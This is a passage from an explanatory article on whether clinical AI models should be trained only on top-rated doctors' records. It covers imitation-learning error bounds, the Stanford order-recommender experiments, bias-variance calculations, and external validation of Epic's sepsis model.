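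Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the general limit as

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

where T is the number of decisions, ε is the error rate in situations that the expert reaches, and each decision costs between 0 and 1. The damage is smaller if the expert could quickly put a mistake right. If u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in situations that the copy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε. A missed dose of a vitamin has a small u, and a missed case of sepsis has a large one.

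Filtering by doctor can remove the examples a model needs after it makes a mistake. A top doctor who recognises sepsis early and gives antibiotics within the hour will have few patients whose sepsis went untreated for a day. But a model that misses the early signs will soon have to recommend treatment for such a patient, with falling blood pressure and failing kidneys. Less skilled doctors' records probably contain more late diagnoses, and so more examples of how to treat the consequences. Specialists who take over failed cases are an exception. The records of the sleep specialist Mao Hongjing, for example, would contain many recoveries but few early cases.

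Researchers disagree about how far errors must compound. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no method can prevent the copy's shortfall relative to the expert from growing with the square of the number of decisions unless it makes further assumptions. Foster and colleagues show that with behaviour cloning using the logarithmic loss described above, the shortfall grows only in proportion to the number of decisions if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the model applies one rule throughout. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copy worse relative to the expert.

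However, their proof assumes that the model could represent the expert's rule exactly from what it observes, which is not true when a doctor relies on unrecorded signs. Doses are also harder to copy because they can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that copying errors in such problems can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

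These results come from mathematics, games and simulated robots, not from patients, and a doctor who reviews each recommendation can stop a run of errors early. The risk is greatest for systems that adjust treatment hour by hour, but errors could also build up more slowly in a model like Penn Medicine's. That model relies heavily on earlier diagnoses, so if a clinician accepted a wrong one, the model would probably suggest it again at the next visit.

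### Consistent experts leave little to compare

When top doctors agree with one another, their decisions are easier to copy, but their records contain little evidence about whether the treatment they agree on works. Suppose 980 of 1,000 similar patients get a drug and 20 do not. If about 10% of each group die, the 95% margin of error on the difference in death rates is about 13 percentage points. With 500 patients in each group, it would be under 4 points. The 20 patients who did not get the drug are probably also unusual.

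Hüyük, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Expertise*, show mathematically that this problem grows with expertise. They define two kinds:

- Predictive expertise: doctors decide according to how much the treatment would change a patient's outcome. They might give a drug to the patients it would help most.
- Prognostic expertise: doctors decide according to how patients would fare with or without treatment. They might give the drug to the sickest patients, even if others would benefit more.

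Write A for the decision, Y₁ for the patient's outcome with treatment and Y₀ for the outcome without it. H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. Then

predictive expertise = 1 − H(A | Y₁ − Y₀) / H(A)

prognostic expertise = 1 − H(A | Y₀, Y₁) / H(A)

Predictive and prognostic expertise each range from 0 to 1. Predictive expertise is 1 if knowing the treatment's effect on each patient would let you predict every decision. It cannot exceed prognostic expertise, because anyone who knows a patient's outcomes with and without treatment also knows the treatment's effect.

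Expertise in this sense doesn't guarantee the best results. A cautious doctor who prescribes only when the benefit is overwhelming may have high expertise and still leave many patients without a drug that would help them.

Hüyük and colleagues then measure how much decisions vary among patients with the same recorded characteristics X, as H(A | X) / H(A), and prove that

expertise + variation among similar patients ≤ 1

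For example, suppose doctors give a drug to 98% of half their patients and to 2% of the other half. The variation among similar patients is 0.14, so expertise could be as high as 0.86. A perfect expert would treat all similar patients alike, leaving no overlap. At the other extreme, a trial that assigns treatment by coin toss has a variation of 1 and an expertise of 0, which makes it ideal for measuring a treatment's effect.

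Filtered records may therefore be enough for copying what top doctors usually do, but they are a poor basis for advising a patient who is allergic to the usual drug, or for finding out whether the top doctors are all wrong to prescribe it.

### When experts' choices reveal what works

Expert decisions are still evidence, because if doctors try to give each patient the best treatment, the one they choose most often for a certain kind of patient is probably the better one. Hüyük and colleagues tested whether software can use these choices to estimate treatment effects. They took real measurements of gene activity, invented outcomes so that they knew each treatment's true effect, and simulated decision-makers with different kinds of expertise.

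They compared a standard method with two others. The "action-predictive" method focuses on the characteristics that predict which treatment people get. The "balancing" method downplays them so that treated and untreated people look alike.

| Average error in the estimated effect | Standard | Action-predictive | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on treatment benefit | 0.784 | 0.751 | 0.936 |
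| Decisions based on other influences on the outcome | 1.483 | 1.495 | 1.439 |

The balancing method discarded useful information when decision-makers chose by benefit, because the characteristics behind their choices also determined how well the treatment worked. Discarding that information helped when they chose for other reasons. The improvements over the standard method were only about 3% to 4%, smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Another procedure, which estimates the kind of expertise present and picks a method to match, had the lowest average error in two of three simulated settings but did slightly worse than the standard method in the third.

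The simulations assumed that the data include everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcomes. Medical records often leave some of this out, but a doctor's choice can still be useful if the model receives it as an input. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) shows that a rule that uses the human's choice can outperform both the human and a rule that ignores the choice. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, use doctors' judgement to separate patients whom an algorithm cannot tell apart. They found that at most levels of a bleeding score, doctors' decisions still predicted which patients with the same score would do badly.

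*Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) extends the idea to a course of treatment. Its rule follows the doctor at first and switches to an algorithm once switching becomes more beneficial. In theory, the rule does at least as well as either the doctor or the algorithm alone. But the necessary data are often missing. In the paper's example, a trial randomly assigned treatments to 630 people with chronic back pain. Researchers could use the data to identify the best rule based on recorded characteristics, but nobody had recorded which treatment each patient's physician would have recommended.

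Expert decisions are most informative when doctors choose by expected benefit and the model has either their recorded reasons or a doctor's current judgement. If the training records come only from top-rated doctors, the doctor giving that judgement must also resemble them. When a leading cardiologist withholds a standard drug, the patient probably has a good medical reason to avoid it, whereas a village doctor may withhold the same drug because the clinic has run out.

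## Deciding whether to filter: top doctors' records compared with everyone's

Top-rated doctors may make better decisions than their colleagues, but keeping only their records leaves a model with fewer and less varied patients. An outcome model has little to gain from this filtering. For an imitation model, the better decisions might outweigh the loss of data, and a research group at Stanford has tested this.

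### The Stanford experiment

Wang, Hom and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation of clinical order patterns machine-learned from clinician cohorts*, trained an order recommender similar to OrderRex on records of patients treated by different groups of doctors, then compared the resulting recommendations. The records came from hospital stays between 2010 and 2013.

The team first compared observed and expected deaths within 30 days among each clinician's patients. They scored the gap with a P-value, which measures how surprising the gap would be if the clinician were average. Of 1,822 clinicians, 397 had unusually low mortality, 110 had unusually high mortality, and the other 1,315 fell in between.

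A ranking by P-value favours busy clinicians. If a clinician has 40 patients, each with a 5% risk of death, there is a 13% chance that none of them will die, so even a perfect record would not have a low P-value. A clinician with 1,000 such patients and 35 deaths, where 50 were expected, would have a much lower one.

Next, the team used propensity scores to make the patient groups comparable. A propensity score is the estimated chance, given a patient's record, that the patient belongs to one group rather than another. Matching patients with similar scores produces groups that are similar in their recorded characteristics, so a difference in orders is less likely to come from a difference in patients. The matched groups contained 1,046 patients of low-mortality clinicians, 1,046 patients of high-mortality clinicians, and 5,230 patients drawn from all clinicians.

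The recommender learns by counting. Chen, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, set out the steps in 2016, though the 2018 settings may have differed:

1. The program turns each patient's record into a timeline of items, such as diagnoses, test results and orders.
2. For every pair of items, it counts the patients who had both within 24 hours.
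3. From these counts, it calculates how strongly each order is associated with a given diagnosis.
4. For a new patient with that diagnosis, it lists the possible orders from the strongest association to the weakest.

The list depends on how the program measures the association between an order and a diagnosis. Suppose 160 of 200 pneumonia patients (80%) get a routine blood count and 120 (60%) get the antibiotic azithromycin. Among 5,000 other patients, 4,000 (80%) get the blood count and 100 (2%) get azithromycin. Ranking orders by how often pneumonia patients get them puts the blood count first. Ranking them by how much more often pneumonia patients get them than other patients do puts azithromycin first, because blood counts are equally common in both groups.

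Wang and colleagues judged the lists in two ways. First, they reviewed the clinical literature by hand for six common reasons for admission, including pneumonia and chest pain, and listed the orders that guidelines support. They compared the program's rankings with this list using AUROC, which here is the chance that the program ranks an order on the list above one that is not on it. Second, they compared the program's predictions with what doctors had ordered for patients whose survival was better than expected.

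| Source of the order list | AUROC against guidelines, range over six diagnoses | Average AUROC against orders for better-than-expected patients |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians' patients | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians' patients | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| The hospital's own order sets | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

Training on all clinicians' records gave better agreement with guidelines for all six diagnoses, since the lowest score from this training was above the highest score from training on low-mortality clinicians' records. Wang and colleagues conclude, a little more cautiously, that learning from all clinicians is at least as robust as learning from a select group. They also published the learned order patterns and the guideline lists, so other researchers can test new recommenders against the same standard.

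Order sets are checklists that hospital committees write for common situations, so they too represent the judgement of a small, selected group. They score low partly because AUROC rewards a complete ranking, and a checklist of 30 orders does not rank the hundreds it leaves out.

### Why training on everyone may have won

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the all-clinician group had five times as many patients. Suppose 100 of the 1,046 patients in the filtered group had pneumonia, and doctors order a certain useful test for 1% of pneumonia patients. There is a 37% chance that the test never appears in those 100 records, and a program that learns by counting cannot recommend an order that is missing from its training records. With 500 pneumonia patients, the chance that it never appears falls below 1%. The experiment did not include a random group of 1,046 patients from all clinicians,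 so it cannot separate the effect of having fewer records from the effect of the choice of doctors.

Wang and colleagues report very small P-values for the differences, below one in 100,000 for the guideline comparison. These rule out chance but can't distinguish between the other possible causes.

The ranking may also have failed to identify better doctors. Mortality rankings are often unreliable when each doctor has few patients, and the records of clinicians whose low mortality was mostly luck would have been no better for training than anyone else's. Hospital patients usually receive orders from several clinicians, so the chart of a patient seen by a low-mortality clinician could easily contain the decisions of a night doctor, a surgeon and a trainee. This would make the two sets of training records more alike.

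Agreement with guidelines is a limited measure of good care. A doctor who notices early that a patient is getting worse may save lives while ordering the same tests as everyone else. Guidelines support common, well-studied orders, and a program trained on thousands of ordinary decisions is good at finding those. Comparing a program's suggestions with the orders given to patients who did better than expected comes closer to measuring health, but some of these patients were probably lucky, and their orders may have had nothing to do with their survival. If a cross-section of the hospital's doctors treated them, the test would also favour the program trained on a cross-section.

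All the clinicians worked at one academic hospital, where they shared laboratories, colleagues and order sets. Differences in practice are probably smaller there than between a leading hospital and a rural clinic, so the potential benefit of filtering was smaller. The risk was also lower, because the program did not have to advise patients in a rural clinic.

A developer who keeps only the best doctors' charts also keeps whatever is unusual about their patients. Wang and colleagues removed much of that difference by matching patients before training, yet their filtered program still did worse than the one trained on everyone's records. This is good evidence against assuming that a mortality filter will improve an order recommender. Because of the matching, however, the result gives little indication of how much more a program trained on a skewed set of patients would harm other patients.

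The Penn Medicine study points the same way and shares the problem of unequal data, since its 25 peer-recommended clinicians supplied far fewer visits.

### When different doctors teach the same thing

Members of the Stanford group also compared a hospital's teaching service, where trainees work in teams under experienced physicians, with an attending-only service, where fully qualified physicians treat patients without trainees. Choosing only records from the attending-only service roughly filters by seniority.

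*Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (2018) reports some differences in practice between the two services, but similar orders at the top of the lists learned from each. Both sets of lists agreed with guidelines. Supervising physicians also shape trainees' orders, so the two services were not fully independent.

If the top of the list is the same whoever supplies the records, a filter can't improve it much. Differences are likely to be further down, among orders that few patients need, where a smaller data set is least reliable. An easy test before any training is to compare what top-rated doctors and their colleagues do for similar patients. If they make the same decisions, filtering discards data without any benefit. If they differ, a clinician can review the cases and judge whether the top-rated doctors' choice is better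 or merely a habit.

### When fewer records are better

More training data does not always improve predictions. Chen and colleagues trained the recommender on Stanford records from different years and tested how well it predicted orders for patients admitted in 2013. Training on 2012 records gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.89 for 2009 records. Of the recommender's top ten suggestions, 37% matched real orders when it was trained on 2012 records and 30% when it was trained on 2009 records. Training on all four years from 2009 to 2012 was no better than training on 2012 alone.

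In follow-up work, the group found that a model trained on just one month of recent records had a higher AUROC (0.91) than one trained on twelve months of older records (0.88).

In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the orders most closely associated with pneumonia included viral tests, isolation and the flu drug oseltamivir. By 2012, antibiotics had replaced them. Chen and colleagues scored the similarity of the two years' lists from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The pneumonia lists scored 0.35, while those for planned chemotherapy, which follows set protocols, scored 0.67.

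So a well-chosen subset can match or beat a much larger pool. The recent records did better because they resembled the patients and practices on which the team tested the program. Filtering by doctor selects for something else and can make the records less like the target population, so this result does little to support it. The team also measured success by agreement with what doctors ordered in 2013, so the program scored higher for matching up-to-date practice, whether or not that practice was better.

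Filtering by doctor can force a developer to use older records. If a developer keeps one doctor in five, and all doctors are equally busy, the chosen doctors take five years to produce as many records as all the doctors produce in one. Some of the chosen doctors will leave during those five years. At Stanford, about a third of the clinicians who wrote orders in one year wrote none in the next. Turnover also affects a developer who ranks doctors on one year's patients and trains on the next year's, because many of the ranked doctors will have no new records.

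### Neural networks and medical language models

These recommenders from the 2010s count pairs of items and treat each pair separately, so they can't apply patterns from one kind of patient to another. Newer neural networks can combine thousands of details and may need fewer examples of each situation. They can also learn a small group's habits more thoroughly.

At the same hospital, *ClinicNet* predicted doctors' orders with an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.805 for logistic regression. That gap is wider than the one in the 2018 experiment between training on low-mortality clinicians' records and training on all clinicians' records. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a developer might gain more from improving the model than from selecting which doctors' records to train it on.

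ClinicNet's developers also compared it with the hospital's order sets, at a setting where each suggested just under half of the orders that doctors placed. About 32% of ClinicNet's suggestions matched a real order, compared with 15% for the order sets. The developers still see value in expert-written order sets, in case past practice was wrong.

Developers of language models more often choose which text to include than which doctors. In *Impact of High-Quality, Mixed-Domain Data on the Performance of Medical Language Models*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues trained versions of Mistral 7B, a small general model, on different materials. Medical professionals chose the core collection, which contained 10,376 textbooks, 2,051 guidelines and 11,332 articles from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. The team deliberately left out research papers, which other developers had used in bulk. MedQA,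 the first test in the table, has questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

| Further training | MedQA | Average of three medical tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 56.7% |
| Expert-chosen textbooks, guidelines and articles | 51.7% | 55.6% |
| The same, plus practice questions and computer-generated text | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| All of the above, plus general non-medical material | 60.5% | 61.2% |

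The final version, Med5, beat medical models of similar size trained on large unfiltered collections. Griot and colleagues credit the quality of the data, but their results support a more modest claim. Training on the expert-chosen texts alone produced no significant gain on MedQA and a clear loss on a test of questions about research papers. Meditron 7B, a rival trained on unfiltered research papers, scored 52% on MedQA, about the same as the version trained on expert-chosen texts alone. The rivals also started from different general models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

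Much of the improvement came from adding other kinds of material, including non-medical text. This is indirect evidence about filtering by doctor, because it involves textbooks and exam questions rather than patient records and patients. But it suggests that carefully chosen material can work better in a broad mixture than alone.

Penn Medicine's model and the herbal-prescription model Lingdan-V2, both from 2026, took that approach, learning first from a wide pool of records and later from a few chosen clinicians. This order exposes the model to many kinds of patients before it learns the preferred decisions, although the later training can still overwrite some of what it learned earlier.

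### Calculating when a filter helps

Wang and colleagues describe the choice between all clinicians and a few experts as a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is error that remains however many records a developer collects. Variance is how much an estimate would change from one sample of patients to another, and it shrinks as the sample grows. If doctors order a test for a share p of the n patients in the records, the typical error in the model's estimate of the right share is

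typical error = √[bias² + p(1 − p)/n]

Suppose doctors should order a certain test for 60% of patients. Top-rated doctors do exactly that, but doctors as a whole order it for only 55%. Training on everyone therefore has a bias of 5 percentage points, and training on top-rated doctors has none. With the same numbers of patients as in the Stanford experiment, the errors are:

| | All doctors | Top-rated doctors |
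|---|---|---|
| Patients in the records | 5,230 | 1,046 |
| Typical error for patients as a whole | 5.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Patients in a group that makes up 1% of the total | 52 | 10 |
| Typical error for that group | 8.5 points | 15 points |

For patients as a whole, training only on top doctors' records is much more accurate than training on everyone's. It is less accurate for a group that makes up 1% of patients, such as people with a rare kidney disease, because ten patients are too few to estimate anything well. The two approaches are equally accurate for a group that makes up about 7% of patients. A developer who looked only at the overall error would therefore choose the filter and not notice that it had made the advice worse for the smaller groups.

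More data can't compensate for a large bias. *EHRs and RCTs* gives a blood pressure example in which a randomised trial of 64 people, 32 on each treatment, is as informative as electronic health records from infinitely many patients. The trial's typical error is 2 points of blood pressure, and the records have a systematic error of the same size that more patients cannot reduce. If ordinary doctors consistently make a serious mistake, a small set of records from doctors who avoid it may be more useful than any number of ordinary charts.

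But the example of the 60% test favors the filter, because it assumes that the ranking finds doctors who make the right decision and that their patients are like other doctors' patients.

Suppose first that the ranking is noisy, so the doctors it picks order the test for 56% of patients instead of 60%. The filter's error for patients as a whole rises from 1.5 to 4.3 points, which is only slightly below the 5.0 points from using everyone's records. The filter now helps only groups that make up more than about 21% of patients.

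Suppose instead that the ranking is perfect but the top doctors' patients are sicker, and 66% of them need the test. The top doctors order it for exactly those patients. A model that learns this rate and applies it to a population where 60% need the test has an error of 6.2 points, which is worse than training on everyone. The model can adjust for the difference if the records show what makes these patients sicker. Otherwise, adding more patients from the same doctors won't help.

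The calculation also makes the Stanford result less surprising. The recommender in Chen and colleagues' version had to rank 1,270 possible orders, and most patients need only a few of them. The variance for rare orders is large compared with any difference between good and average doctors, so having five times as many patients would help considerably. A model that makes one common decision, such as whether to give a standard drug after a heart attack, is a better candidate for filtering.

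### A four-way comparison

A developer who still has the discarded records can find out directly whether filtering helps. The test needs four versions of the same model:

- one trained on the top-rated doctors' records;
- one trained on a random sample of everyone's records, with the same number of patients;
- one trained on all the records;
- one trained on all the records, with more weight on those of better-rated doctors.

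The Stanford experiment did not include a random sample of the same size as the low-mortality group. Low-mortality training scored 0.87 against better-than-expected cases, and all-clinician training scored 0.91. If a random sample of 1,046 patients had scored 0.83, choosing low-mortality doctors would have raised the score by 0.04, and the filtered model would have scored below the all-clinician model only because it trained on fewer patients. If the random sample had scored 0.90, choosing those doctors would have lowered the score by 0.03, and collecting more of their records might not have helped. The published scores are consistent with either possibility. Because one random sample may score unusually high or low by chance, the developer should draw perhaps 20 and look at the spread of scores.

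A random sample differs from the filtered records in both its doctors and its patients. To separate the two effects, the developer can train another model on a sample of the same size from other doctors, chosen so that its patients match the top-rated doctors' patients in age, severity and diagnosis. If the filtered model outperforms the model trained on this matched sample but does worse than the one trained on the random sample, then probably the top-rated doctors' decisions are worth copying but their records cover too narrow a range of patients.

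The weighted version keeps every kind of patient in the training data but gives better decisions more influence. For instance, each record from a top-rated doctor might count three times as much as any other. This also shifts the mix of patients towards those doctors' patients, so the developer should adjust the mix to match the target population by using importance weights, which count under-represented kinds of patients more heavily.

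All versions of the model need testing on doctors whose records none of them used. If the developer set aside only some of each doctor's patients, a model could score well by recognising that doctor's habits. In a hospital, where several doctors may treat the same patient, the developer must also remove from training any patient whom a test doctor treated. The test doctors should come from every part of the ranking, and the developer should report their patients' results separately for each part. If a developer sets aside 100 doctors and divides them into fifths by rank, each fifth contains only 20, so a couple of unusual doctors can change the score for that fifth. Repeating the calculation with different random selections of the test doctors shows how much the score varies.

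The right score depends on the type of model. For an outcome model, the developer can compare predicted deaths with actual deaths, using both AUROC and calibration. For an imitation model, scoring by agreement with the test doctors would reward copying their mistakes. It is fairer to compare the model's recommendations with guideline lists like Stanford's, or to have them rated by reviewers who don't know which model produced each one. Both methods still depend on current medical opinion, so where patients are assigned to doctors almost at random, the patients' later health is a valuable extra check.

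Before seeing any scores, the developer should decide how large a loss for a small group would rule out the filter. Otherwise, a gain for the many patients with ordinary chest pain can easily hide worse advice for the few who also have failing kidneys. If the filtered model does better for top-rated doctors' patients but worse for other doctors' patients, a hospital could still use it in the top-rated doctors' clinics and the model trained on all the records elsewhere.

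## Checking accuracy on patients outside the filtered records

Whichever records a developer trains on, someone has to check the model's accuracy on the target population. The best way is to compare its predictions with those patients' outcomes. A developer who lacks the outcomes may still have the patients' characteristics, or at least some averages from a census, but the check becomes less reliable as the data become less detailed.

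### Testing on doctors and hospitals the model has never seen

As in the four-way comparison, the test patients should belong to doctors whose records the model never used. Researchers often skip this step. *Video-based formative and summative assessment of surgical tasks using deep learning* reports that most papers on one popular dataset for grading surgeons' skill test a model on surgeons whose other attempts are in the training data, instead of holding out all of one surgeon's attempts at a time.

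Models can score considerably lower at hospitals left out of training. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* trained models to identify the germ behind a respiratory infection at seven hospitals in Sichuan, China. The average AUROC fell from 0.770 in ordinary testing to 0.684 at a hospital left out of training. The seven hospitals shared a protocol and a laboratory workflow, so the drop could be larger between hospitals with less in common. *Comparing conventional and Bayesian workflows for clinical outcome prediction modelling* tested models for patients with COVID-19 at separate hospitals and found that calibration was reasonable on the training data but weak at the new hospitals.

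The developer should report the results separately by setting and kind of patient as well as by doctor rank. A report on an outcome model might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Test patients | AUROC | Average predicted risk of death | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients of the top-rated doctors | 0.84 | 8% | 8% |
| Patients of middle-ranked doctors, same hospital | 0.83 | 9% | 12% |
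| Patients of low-ranked doctors, same hospital | 0.83 | 9% | 14% |
| Patients at a community hospital | 0.74 | 6% | 6% |

In the same hospital, the model ranks other doctors' patients well but underestimates their risk. At the community hospital, the average predicted risk is right, but the model is worse at distinguishing patients who die from those who survive. Averaging all four rows would hide both problems.

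If the ranking uses mortality, the test patients, like the training patients, must come from a different period than the ranking data. Otherwise, some doctors will rank low partly because more of their patients died by chance, and a correct model will appear to underestimate those patients' risk.

A developer can also calculate the gap between actual and predicted death rates for each doctor, but most of these gaps will be noisy. If a doctor has 200 patients with an average predicted risk of 10%, chance alone typically moves the death rate by about 2 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. The same gap across 20 doctors and 4,000 patients is much less likely to be. *Impact of data on generalization of AI for surgical intelligence applications* reports accuracy surgeon by surgeon for a model that analyses surgical videos. Only 11 of 36 identified surgeons had more than ten videos.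 Accuracy was similar for most of those 11, but a few had too few test videos to judge.

A gap can also reflect the doctor's diagnostic skill. *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (2019) compared a model's predicted risk of bacterial infection with the true cause, accounting for which patients each physician had treated. Some physicians distinguished bacterial from other infections better than the model did. This ability tended to be greater in clinics with more patients per physician and lower in those with older physicians, which is a slight reason not to rank doctors by seniority.

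The test patients must not pass through the same filter as the training patients. In *Estimating Real World Performance of a Predictive Model*, Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs examined the effect of such filtering on a model that predicts whether a patient admitted to hospital will reach the end of life within a year. One version used a common selection rule that works backwards from each patient's death or last visit and keeps a single admission, which discarded about three-quarters of the 98,946 admissions. The other version kept 92,148.

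When the team tested each version on held-out parts of its own training data, the AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.899 for the selective version and 0.904 for the inclusive one. They then tested both on 17,868 admissions from the following year, without applying the selection rule. The AUROC fell to 0.832 for the selective version and 0.883 for the inclusive one. The selective version also did worse on AUPRC (0.416 compared with 0.565), a measure that is high when a model finds most of the patients at risk without raising many false alarms. The selective version had far fewer records to learn from, which may explain part of the difference. But testing it only on selected patients would not have revealed its drop in accuracy.

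### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known failure of this kind is Epic's model for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic built the model on records from three health care organisations and released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Nobody had selected the records by doctor, but the hospitals faced the same question of whether a model built on a narrow set of patients would work on theirs.

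Epic's fact sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, about one in eight of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%.

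Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic's definition used only billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The timing of the predictions mattered even more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions:

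| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before the first sign that staff were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

The signs that a doctor suspected sepsis were antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the criteria. Before any of them appeared, the model did no better than guessing. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from having less data early in a stay, but the pattern suggests the model often detected that a doctor was already worried. A model trained on doctors who recognise sepsis unusually early could rely on their orders in the same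 way, and would then give late warnings in hospitals where doctors place those orders later.

The sepsis model's results elsewhere were also mostly disappointing. According to TechTarget, a systematic review by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, found an average AUROC of 0.65.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems:

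| Health system | AUROC | Score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | Correct alerts at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan (academic) | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University (academic) | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (academic and community) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (a public-service hospital in Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUROC at the same sites was 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also depended less on doctors' actions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) uses the updated model to argue that hospitals should measure each model's accuracy on predictions made before clinicians recognise the illness, rather than infer it from overall accuracy or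 an earlier version.

The same alert threshold can catch very different shares of sepsis cases at different hospitals. A threshold of 35 would catch about 60% of cases at MetroHealth but far fewer at Michigan, where catching 60% would require a threshold of 14. The model was less accurate at the two academic centres, possibly because their patients are more complex and more often develop sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict. A model can therefore be less accurate for a famous hospital's patients than for a community hospital's.

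All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients first, so the study doesn't show how the model would perform without that adjustment. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the patients became septic in their first hour without a blood count, when the model gives no reliable score. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version of the model.

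### Running the model silently

At the hospitals Wong and colleagues studied, staff could see the new model's alerts. A nurse or doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. An alert could therefore lead to a patient being counted as having sepsis, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

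A silent trial avoids this. The model runs on current patients, and the hospital stores its predictions without showing them to anyone treating those patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine acute-care hospitals. They trained the model on about 250,000 of the group's own encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024 it scored each adult patient every 15 minutes, and the team compared the scores with what happened in 198,494 encounters.

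| Encounters | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Academic hospitals | 3,354 | 0.88 |
| Community hospitals | 2,376 | 0.90 |
| Small "critical access" hospitals | 102 | 0.89 |
| Emergency patients sent home | 374 | 0.92 |
| Emergency patients admitted to hospital | 4,328 | 0.75 |

The model was about equally accurate in all three kinds of hospital, which is reassuring, although it was trained on data from the same hospital group. The last row is the most informative. Two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. They are fairly easy to distinguish from the seriously ill, which raises the overall AUROC. The model was much less accurate among emergency patients sick enough to be admitted, the group in which most of the sepsis occurred.

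The AUROC also depended on the definition of sepsis, with the same predictions scoring 0.85 under one standard definition and 0.94 under another. A developer should therefore choose the definition before the trial starts and apply it identically to top-rated doctors' patients and everyone else's.

For a model trained on filtered records, the hospital should also store the rank of each patient's doctor. A silent trial works for imitation models too, if reviewers later compare the stored recommendations with the doctors' decisions without knowing which came from the model.

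### Comparing patients when their outcomes are unknown

Sometimes the developer has the target patients' characteristics but not their outcomes. For example, a hospital considering the model might share last month's admissions before one-year survival is known. The developer can then check whether these patients differ from the training patients, but not whether the model predicts their outcomes accurately.

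The simplest comparison uses the standardised mean difference, which Equiflow calculates at each exclusion in a participant flow diagram. If the average age is 58 among the top-rated doctors' patients and 64 among the target patients, with a standard deviation of 15 years in both groups, the standardised mean difference is 0.4. A developer can also calculate it from published means and variances alone. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) uses a cut-off of 0.05, stricter than the 0.1 that Equiflow's developers suggest, to list characteristics that may have influenced selection.

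Averages can match when the patients don't. A clinic that sees only 40-year-olds and 80-year-olds can have the same average age as one that sees only 60-year-olds. Borland, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Tracking and Detailed Subset Comparison for High-Dimensional Data*, compare whole distributions instead, using the Hellinger distance:

H = √[½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²]

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the two groups that fall in category i. The distance H is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. If 60% of one group and 20% of the other are severely ill, H is 0.30. Borland and colleagues' software calculates H for every recorded diagnosis and procedure, because a filter can change characteristics nobody was checking. For example, selecting patients who take one drug also removes most patients who take a second drug that is dangerous in combination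 with it. In a dozen searches of real medical data, the results contained an average of 13,997 different codes, too many to compare by eye.

Even these comparisons look at one characteristic at a time. The filtered records might include as many old patients and as many patients with kidney disease as the target population, but nobody who is both. To find such gaps, the developer can train a classifier to tell the two populations apart:

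1. Put equal numbers of training patients and target patients into one table, without their outcomes.
2. Label each patient with the population they came from.
3. Train a model to predict the label from the patient's characteristics.
4. Measure its AUROC on patients left out of this training.

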